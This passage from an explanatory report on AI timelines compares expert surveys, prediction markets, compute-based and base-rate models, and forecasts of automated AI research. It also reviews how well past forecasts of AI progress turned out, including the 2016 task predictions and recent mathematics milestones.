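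Grace also argues that the survey contained few enthusiasts. This is useful for dates, because it limits how much those enthusiasts could have changed the result. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 7.6% who had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI were all certain it would come by 2047, and that none of them belonged in the sample. Without them, the average probability for 2047 would fall from 50% to about 46%:

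(50 − 7.6) / (100 − 7.6) × 100 ≈ 46

The average curve for the full sample takes 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%, and it rises fastest at the start. Removing these people would therefore delay the 50% date by less than eight years. That limit doesn't apply to the effect of milder interest, which is much more common and harder to measure.

Grace's reply makes only one point specifically about dates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than others and were less likely to respond, so Grace concludes that an unbiased survey would have given an earlier date. That is correct, but the effect is small. These researchers made up about 39% of the respondents who gave a region. If they were 84% as likely to reply as the average person, their share should have been about 46%. Their dates were 11 years earlier than everyone else's, so correcting their share would make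 the combined date earlier by about 0.07 × 11 years, or nine months.

Grace suggests a better test would be to offer some people much more than $50 and see whether the answers change. If more of them replied and predicted later dates, that would support the critics. AI Impacts has not reported such an experiment.

### Which researchers give earlier dates?

The largest difference in the 2016 survey was between researchers educated in Asia and those educated in North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that those educated in Asia expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 30 years, and those educated in North America in 74 years. The difference between these groups was still statistically significant in 2022 and 2023. It has probably shrunk, although the 11-year gap reported for 2023 is between Asia and all other regions combined, not North America alone.

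Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019. Timelines were about 38% shorter for people educated in Asia than for those educated in North America, though the paper gives 49% because of the same mistake as with question format. Like the question-format result, this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

The 2018 survey recorded where people lived, not where they had studied, and its results show the opposite pattern. In all five scenarios, Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated later dates for people living in Asia than for people living in North America, though they did not test this difference directly. Many researchers educated in Asia work in North America, so the two results could both be right, but nobody has shown what causes either.

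**Academia and industry.** People in industry were much less likely to answer the 2023 survey, but Grace and colleagues found that most personal characteristics, apart from region, had no significant link to the expected date of HLMI. In 2019, academics gave timelines about 19% longer than people in industry, after adjusting for other characteristics. The margin of error runs from 16% shorter to 69% longer, so the survey could have missed a sizeable difference. "Industry" also covers far more than the few companies building the most advanced models.

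**Seniority.** Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the dates respondents gave in the 2023 survey. However, Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups on each measure, with only 36 to 65 people per group, so they could have detected only large differences. The 2019 survey also found no significant effect of citations or years since graduation. The samples do have too few senior researchers, but there is no sign that this changes the date much.

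A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues is the closest published evidence on whether prior thought about the subject affects the dates experts give. They asked people how familiar they were with AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI. People who knew more about it gave slightly later dates, though the difference was not significant. This counts against the idea that safety enthusiasts make the forecasts too early. But people who chose to attend conferences on human-level AI gave clearly earlier dates, so the kind of interest may matter more than the amount.

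### Do people predict human-level AI for just before their own death?

A popular theory is that people predict that great technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives, just in time for them to benefit. It is called the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

The 2019 survey seems at first to support it. Respondents had graduated in 2009 on average, so a typical one was probably in their early thirties and would turn 80 in the late 2060s. As a group, they gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060.

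But the theory also predicts that older people will give earlier dates. Someone aged 30 should expect to wait about 50 years, and someone aged 60 about 20. The surveys show no clear relationship between age and predicted date. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey were older than the average academic, yet their median date of 2050 was as late as that of any other group. That date was 37 years away, and many of them could expect to die before then.

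The theory also can't explain the 2023 survey results. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in little over a year, but researchers' life expectancy can't have changed by anything like that much. In the same survey, the people who forecast FAOL gave a date 69 years later than those who forecast HLMI, although AI Impacts had assigned them at random, so their life expectancies must have been similar. Age might still slightly influence some people's answers, but it can't determine the dates.

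### Are these differences larger than the effects of wording?

The table compares the main differences in 50% dates.

| Comparison | Survey | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about tasks and about occupations | ESPAI 2023 | 69 years |
| Fixed probabilities and fixed years | ESPAI 2023 | 17 years |
| First degree in Asia and elsewhere | ESPAI 2023 | 11 years |
| AGI conferences and the three other groups | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 8 to 10 years |
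| Authors at the two original conferences and at the new venues only | ESPAI 2023 | 3 months |

Question wording usually affects forecasts more than the choice of experts does, but not always. In 2016, the 44-year difference between Asia and North America was about three times the difference between question formats. In 2019, the two effects were similar. When Zhang and colleagues included both in one analysis, an Asian education was associated with timelines about 39% shorter, and the fixed-probabilities format with timelines 43% shorter. The same warning about multiple comparisons applies here.

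Question wording usually shifts the published date more than differences between groups of experts do, even when the effects are similar in size. Everyone who is asked a question sees its wording, whereas a difference between groups matters only to the extent that the sample has the wrong mix of people. If AI Impacts had surveyed only researchers educated in Asia in 2023, its HLMI date would have been about seven years earlier. If it had asked its original sample only about occupations, the date would have been 69 years later.

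## Do other forecasters and methods give a different date?

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of published researchers each time. Other forecasters survey the same people repeatedly, pool the estimates of volunteers who compete to be accurate, or calculate a date from trends. The dates by which these other forecasters give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving range from 2027 to the 2050s.

### A standing panel of experts

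The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They include highly cited AI scientists and people from policy organisations, as well as prominent economists and technical staff at the leading AI companies, two groups that ESPAI mostly misses. However, the sample depends on the organisers' view of who is prominent.

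The institute asks members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in other subjects, the same questions. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public site for forecasting world events.

In LEAP's first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Individual experts disagreed much more than these groups did. Across all the questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

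LEAP asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
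- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

This target is easier than HLMI in most ways, because it leaves out physical work and the machine can fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost more than a worker. It is harder in that the machine has to beat very good professionals and somebody has to be selling it.

Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but with the year 2047.

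The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100, so it is not a 50% date in the usual sense. For someone who holds all the median expert's answers, the overall chance in each year is 0.8 times the conditional one:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On a straight line between the last two rows, this person reaches 50% about halfway, in 2057.

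That calculation is only an illustration. The institute took the median of each answer separately, so possibly no panelist gave all four median values. Experts who gave a low probability of AGI before 2100 may also have given late years, in which case multiplying the medians would misstate the typical overall forecast. Anyone who gave less than 50% for the whole century has no 50% date before 2100, and counting those people would require the individual answers. Still, the example shows that quoting 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI makes them sound more confident than they were.

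The same survey asked how large an effect AI will have had by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The top two levels are a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution, and a change as momentous as the rise of humans. Together they come close to the definition of transformative AI. Experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI will reach one of these levels by 2040, up from 32% in the summer of 2025. Superforecasters gave about a 32% chance.

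The 35% is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 in the table, which would make sense if many panelists think AI could transform the world before it can do nearly all office work. But the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians, so they aren't strictly comparable.

### The 23% that was not a probability

LEAP often asks people to predict what the panel will say, and in 2025 this caused a mistake in its report. The first survey described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the report originally described as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

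Yarrow Bouchard noticed the discrepancy, and titotal, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why it matters. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of panelists to call it rapid if it happens, and 20% to call it rapid even if it doesn't. The share of the panel they should expect to choose "rapid" is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

A person who has the same view of the panel and answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance, because (23 − 20)/(90 − 20) ≈ 0.04. The published figure could therefore come from people who thought rapid progress very unlikely but expected some of their colleagues to see it even if it didn't happen.

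It could also come from people misreading the question, which was three and a half pages long. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took the survey, admitted that he misread it. Others probably did too, since the report's text and footnote each described a slightly different question from the one in the survey.

The LEAP team corrected the wording, and the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The team also defended asking about the panel. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and nobody could then score a direct forecast, but counting the panel's votes gives a definite answer. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal accepted this as a fair point.

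The team had a good reason to ask the question, but the 23% still can't be used as evidence of what experts believe about AI. titotal suggested also asking for the direct probability, but scoring only the forecast about the panel.

The 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but panelists estimate the chance that a majority of the panel will agree AGI has arrived, so their answers are real probabilities. The answers depend on both when AGI arrives and when the panel recognizes it. If a panelist expects experts to argue for five years about whether a system qualifies, the date they give will be about five years after they expect the system to arrive.

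### Volunteers on Metaculus

Metaculus publishes questions about the future, pools forecasts from anyone who wants to answer, and tracks the forecasts' accuracy. In August 2020 it opened the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, which about 1,900 forecasters had answered by the second half of 2026.

The full criteria also appear on Manifold's copy of the question, where people bet on the date. A single AI system must be able to:

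- pass for a human in a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a standard set of questions from many fields;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

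It must also be a single system, not a bundle of specialised ones, so it should be able, for instance, to report on its progress while building the car. The question can resolve without a full demonstration if the developers credibly state that their system meets the criteria or a committee of three decides that it does.

These tests are much narrower than HLMI. A machine could pass all four without being able to run a law firm or nurse a patient. But the tests do include physical work, which LEAP's definition leaves out. A system that could do every office job but couldn't fit small parts together would meet LEAP's definition of AGI but not Metaculus's.

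The 50% date has moved a long way since 2022, and not always in the same direction:

| When the forecast stood | 50% date |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 2058 |
| July 2022 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

The dates for 2022 come from Our World in Data, and the one for February 2026 comes from Longterm Wiki's copy of the page. The 18-year fall in 2022 followed several AI advances that came sooner than many people had expected. AI Impacts surveyed researchers that summer, and their HLMI date was only one year earlier than in 2016. Metaculus forecasters may have reacted faster because they can revise a forecast whenever they like and get credit for being right early. They may also have overreacted to a few striking results, though the date would then probably have moved back towards 2058 by now.

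In the latest of these forecasts, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. In February 2025, the corresponding dates were October 2026 and April 2038. The median has moved only seven months later since then, but the forecasters have become more certain about the timing, with the span between the two dates shrinking from eleven and a half years to eight and a half.

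Metaculus also has an easier question, about a "weakly general" AI system, and its 50% date in the same period was September 2027, about three years earlier. On Manifold the expected year for the harder question has been 2036, but this is a mean rather than a median, so it doesn't show that bettors there think AGI is less likely to come soon.

### Calculating a date from computing power

A forecasting model calculates a date from measurements and assumptions, so readers can dispute a particular assumption instead of an expert's overall impression. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study, whose dates appear on Roser's chart.

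Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, and in particular a program that could do roughly everything an educated person can do remotely from a computer. The program would work a hundred times faster than a person and cost no more to employ. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a program with the methods of 2020, and when someone could afford that much.

Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation training would take. One hypothesis, the "lifetime anchor", is that it would take as much as a brain performs from birth to about age 32, or roughly a billion seconds. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, to take a round number, the total is 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations. Other hypotheses assume different amounts of training, and Cotra combined them all, weighting each by how plausible it seemed.

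The second half of the calculation extrapolates past trends in the price of computing and in spending on it. Let C be the computation that training needs, A the amount a developer can afford today, and g the factor by which A grows each year. The wait in years is then:

n = log(C/A) / log(g)

Because of the logarithms, even an enormous error in C has a limited effect on the date. If the affordable amount doubles every two years and the true requirement is a thousand times the estimate, reaching it takes about ten more doublings, or twenty years. Faster growth would shorten that delay. The method is therefore usable despite a very poor understanding of the brain, though twenty years is still a large error in a timeline.

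Cotra acknowledged that the idea of measuring the brain's computation is "conceptually fraught and empirically murky". Cotra considered scenarios from 2040 to 2090 plausible, and the 2022 revision moved the central date from 2050 to the early end of that range.

Even if the estimate of C is right, enough computation doesn't guarantee the result, because someone also has to find suitable training methods and data. But better algorithms could produce the same program with much less computation than 2020 methods would need. Cotra's date is therefore best read as an estimate of when a lack of computation stops being a major obstacle.

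### Base rates

Other models ignore what AI systems can do and look only at how long people have been trying. The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is:

P = m / (n + m + 1)

Serious work on AI began in about 1956, so by 2026 there had been n = 70 years without human-level AI. The chance of it arriving reaches 50% after m = n + 1 = 71 more years, in 2097.

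That date depends on counting each year as an attempt. If each unit of research effort counts as an attempt instead, the chance reaches 50% once the total effort since 1956 has doubled, which might take only a decade because the field has grown so quickly. The rule doesn't determine which unit is right, and the choice moves the date by about sixty years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" applies this kind of reasoning much more carefully, using evidence from other technologies to help choose the starting assumptions.

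Such a model is useful to someone who distrusts all judgments about current systems, because it shows what forecast the long wait alone would justify. But it is a poor final forecast because it gives 2097 whether the best AI of 2026 can barely play chess or can do a programmer's work for a day.

David Roodman's model is based on the history of world economic output. It concerns annual growth of more than 30%, which would be transformative whatever caused it. Roodman concluded that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI. This gives some support to the idea of transformative AI, but the model doesn't forecast what machines will be able to do.

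### Forecasting the automation of AI research

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when AI will be able to take over the work of building better AI. It became well known for Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story in which this happens in 2027. The team considered 2027 the most likely year, but many readers mistook it for a 50% date. The team's 50% dates were somewhat later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities.

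The group's dates have since moved in both directions. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), an improved model published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, faster progress had reversed some of that delay. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

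The method that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that August is simple enough to work through. It uses the "uplift" from AI, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

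log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. A doubling every three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would move the date to November 2027. The inputs are people's estimates of their own productivity, and the group suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate theirs.

In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts within days, concluding in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

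They were forecasting a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
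| Extending the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect on software research for each point gained on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keeping only those runs of the group's full model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

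All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from one company, and several use staff reports or METR's estimate. The February date is also weak because it comes from a small and unusual set of simulated futures. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, the full model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and say their attempt to find out why is highly preliminary.

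METR's estimate is nevertheless evidence that the automation of AI research has advanced faster than they expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the team has moved its forecast too far, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

### A superhuman AI researcher is not human-level AI

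A machine could be superhuman at AI research without being able to teach a class, cook a meal or argue a case in court. The group uses a separate name, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, for systems that are better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives them a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This category still falls short of HLMI because it leaves out physical work.

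They expect the two milestones to come close together because automated researchers would quickly build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's report is evidence only about AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on collecting data in those fields, which a better AI researcher can't necessarily speed up. The acceleration of Anthropic's research is no reason for someone who already held this view to abandon it.

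Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly distinguishes when AI research becomes fully automated from whether progress then keeps accelerating. Davidson considers the METR report strong evidence for an earlier date and moderate evidence for continued acceleration. Tadepalli's objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated, so even if everyone agreed that an AI researcher would arrive in 2027, the date of human-level AI would remain open.

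### Company leaders and their staff

By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Murphy and colleagues say such predictions range from 2026 to 2029. The AI Futures Project found that the earliest dates, 2027 and 2028, came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

These statements are hard to compare with survey results. A chief executive who expects AGI "within five years" usually hasn't said how likely that is or what would count as AGI. Company leaders can see unreleased models, but they also have to attract investors and staff, and predicting a near date helps with both. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged the leaders' forecasts of recent progress only slightly too optimistic, but those forecasts covered shorter periods than these.

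Not all forecasters have moved steadily towards earlier dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts changes in 15 forecasts, mostly by well-known individuals, using roughly the same definition of AGI. Between 2025 and early 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Kokotajlo and the Metaculus community all moved to later dates. Everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

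There is less evidence about what staff expect. LEAP includes technical employees of the leading companies, and its industry members as a group did not differ systematically from the other experts. But those employees are only part of the industry group, so they could forecast clearly earlier dates without changing the group's result much.

### How much of the gap is about definitions?

The table puts the main forecasts side by side.

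| Forecaster | Target | Date of forecast | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Nearly all non-physical work, as recognised by most of the panel | April–May 2026 | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall, as an illustration |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | Four tests, including robotic assembly | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |
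| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2022 | 2040 |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | Around the end of 2027 or later (35–65% before 2028) |
| Heads of three AI companies | AGI, with no common definition | By April 2025 | None given; "within five years" |

Some of the gaps clearly come from different definitions. Metaculus users expect the weakly general system three years before the general one, although both questions are on the same site and draw similar numbers of forecasters. Definitions also account for part of the gap between Metaculus and ESPAI's HLMI date of 2047, since passing four tests is easier than doing every task. It is impossible to tell how much of that gap they account for, because the ESPAI answers are also about three years older.

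All the Metaculus forecasts since 2022 are for the same question, so the date moved from 2058 to 2030 because forecasters changed their minds or new ones joined, not because the question became easier.

The AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts make the most informative comparison because their targets are close. Lifland and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, require AI to beat the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while LEAP requires it to beat the 90th percentile at 90% of tasks. The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier date even though its target is harder on performance. Even its most cautious author sees at least a 35% chance before 2028, while a panelist with the median LEAP answers sees about a 20% chance by 2039.

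Differences in the questions account for part of this gap. LEAP's question requires the system to be on sale at a limited price and most of the panel to recognise it. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas LEAP's experts could allow for a slowdown. LEAP also finished its survey six months before METR's report, which moved the AI Futures Project's dates by more than a year. Together, these differences might explain several years of the gap, but hardly two decades. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, definitions explain some of the disagreement, but a substantial part remains when people share both a definition and the same information.

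## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Nobody yet has a record of being right about human-level AI, which makes it harder to choose between LEAP's date of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's much earlier ones. A 50% date is also hard to score, even after the year has passed.

Researchers often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

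B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability someone gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 if the event happens and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 if it doesn't. The researchers who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 will get the same score for that answer whether or not HLMI arrives by then.

A set of 50% dates is more informative than a single one, because about half the events should have happened by their dates if the forecasts are well calibrated. The best evidence therefore comes from nearer milestones, which the same people forecast in the same surveys. The other evidence comes from predictions of human-level AI whose dates have already passed.

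### Predictions that have expired

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work people can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Both deadlines passed without anything close to such a machine.

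For a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and much like those that had already failed. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a similar pattern, called Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt, in which human-level AI always seems to be about thirty years away.

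These failures show that eminent people can be wrong by decades, but they are weaker evidence that forecasters generally predict dates that are too early. As long as human-level AI hasn't arrived, any prediction whose date has passed must have been too early. Anyone in 1970 who was too pessimistic would have named a year that is still in the future, so we can't see their mistake yet.

Some of the dates forecast in surveys have also passed. The median answer to Michie's 1972 poll was 2022, which was too early. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, and the 2016 ESPAI respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. Neither of these 10% forecasts did badly, since an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

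### How the 2016 task forecasts looked in 2023

The 2016 ESPAI also asked about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Grace and colleagues pointed out at the time that many of the predicted dates fell within a decade, so people could use them to check how reliable the experts were.

Levermore (2023) graded the tasks that February, using the median answers of people given fixed probabilities. The survey called a task feasible if a leading laboratory could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore therefore compared what AI had publicly done by early 2023 with the forecasts for a year earlier. Sorting the published answers by probability gives this result:

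| Chance that respondents gave | Number of tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% or more | 8 | 4 |

Respondents expected about nine achievements in total and there were ten, which is good calibration for such a small set. The Brier score was 0.21. Levermore found that multiplying all the waiting times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Up to then, there was no sign that researchers were generally too optimistic or too pessimistic.

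The experts were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. They had some idea, since shuffling their dates at random among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31, but giving every task the same 31% chance (10 in 32), a figure known only with hindsight, would have matched their score of 0.21. Levermore's method rounds probabilities down, which makes the experts look somewhat worse than they were.

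Alexander's grading agrees almost completely. The two lists of achieved tasks differ only on the high-school history essay, which Alexander counted and Levermore didn't.

### Why the 2022 forecasts did worse

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated the 32 questions, including some about tasks that AI could already do. A program had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

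Questions about things that have already happened are confusing, so these answers may not be a fair test of the forecasts. The tasks that ChatGPT achieved are a better test because OpenAI released it about three months after the survey. Alexander's judges credited it with five of the tasks, and respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, whatever the current date. They might say "ten years" for a moderately hard task in 2016 and say it again in 2022. If that is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because the numbers they tended to give happened to match the pace of progress in the years that followed.

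Levermore's figures fit this explanation. In 2016 the median forecast was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 tasks, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, assembling Lego and outrunning people over five kilometres. Separate assessments of such different problems would be unlikely to all produce the same number. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date for a task moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if the predicted wait had stayed the same.

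The table compares forecasts with outcomes for nine of the 32 tasks, chosen because their outcomes are reasonably clear and because they include both early and late arrivals. The forecasts are the median 50% dates that Alexander gives.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
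| Transcribe accented speech as well as people do | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Handle phone banking as well as people do | 2022 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by early 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by early 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By October 2026 |
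| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | October 2026, at least for the proofs |

As of 2023, AI had missed the forecast dates for phone banking, laundry, Angry Birds, beating the best StarCraft players, and beating novices at Atari games after twenty minutes of practice. Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

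The missed forecasts about games are weaker evidence of over-optimism than the missed forecast about laundry. The question was whether a leading laboratory could succeed within a year if it tried, and companies that can sell chatbots have little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds. Firms have obvious commercial reasons to build a robot that handles clothes, so the lack of one in 2023 is more likely to reflect real difficulty.

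### The mathematics forecasts

The largest errors are in mathematics. In 2016, survey respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 2046 and to prove theorems fit for top journals twenty years later. In 2023, respondents expected the novel within ten years. According to VentureBeat, they expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years (2045) and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years (2050).

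(The 2045 date doesn't mean that researchers became more pessimistic after 2022. It comes from a different calculation, and when Grace and colleagues compared like with like, they found practically no change in the theorem forecasts.)

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the pattern of the prime numbers and is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University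 of Waterloo, in which a second, independently written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems.

The Riemann proof may not meet the exact wording of the 2023 question, which required AI to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans". Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude for months. But most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt. Todd also writes that AI seems to have solved another Millennium Prize problem that September, although formal validation could take several years. Even without the Riemann proof, it would be hard to argue that the milestone is decades away.

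The question about publishable theorems requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, so solving problems that mathematicians have already posed meets only half of the requirement. The question about the novel is harder to judge than either of the other questions, because the novel only has to be good enough for the bestseller list, and a proof checker can't determine that.

The median researcher surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of being able to produce publishable theorems by 2026, a 50% chance by 2066 and a 90% chance by 2106. Success in 2026 was therefore surprising but not absurd. The forecast for the Putnam contest was further off, because respondents didn't give AI even a 10% chance of succeeding until 2031.

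Later forecasters had less excuse for their errors. Todd reports that the median respondent to AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose results appear in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, expected in December 2024 that AI would need until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved such a problem less than two years after that forecast.

### LEAP's hits and misses

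LEAP asked a similar question in 2025, but the dispute about human guidance doesn't affect it, because it counts AI that either solves a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helps to solve one. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and Aigazine reports that the figure for 2030 was 20%. The Riemann proof clearly counts, so it happened within about a year of the forecasts.

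For someone who gave both of these answers, the 2030 forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the 2040 forecast scores 0.16. The 2030 score is much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. But one surprise can't show that a panel is badly calibrated, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. LEAP's other technical forecasts also look too cautious, which is stronger evidence of poor calibration.

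In late 2025, the panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

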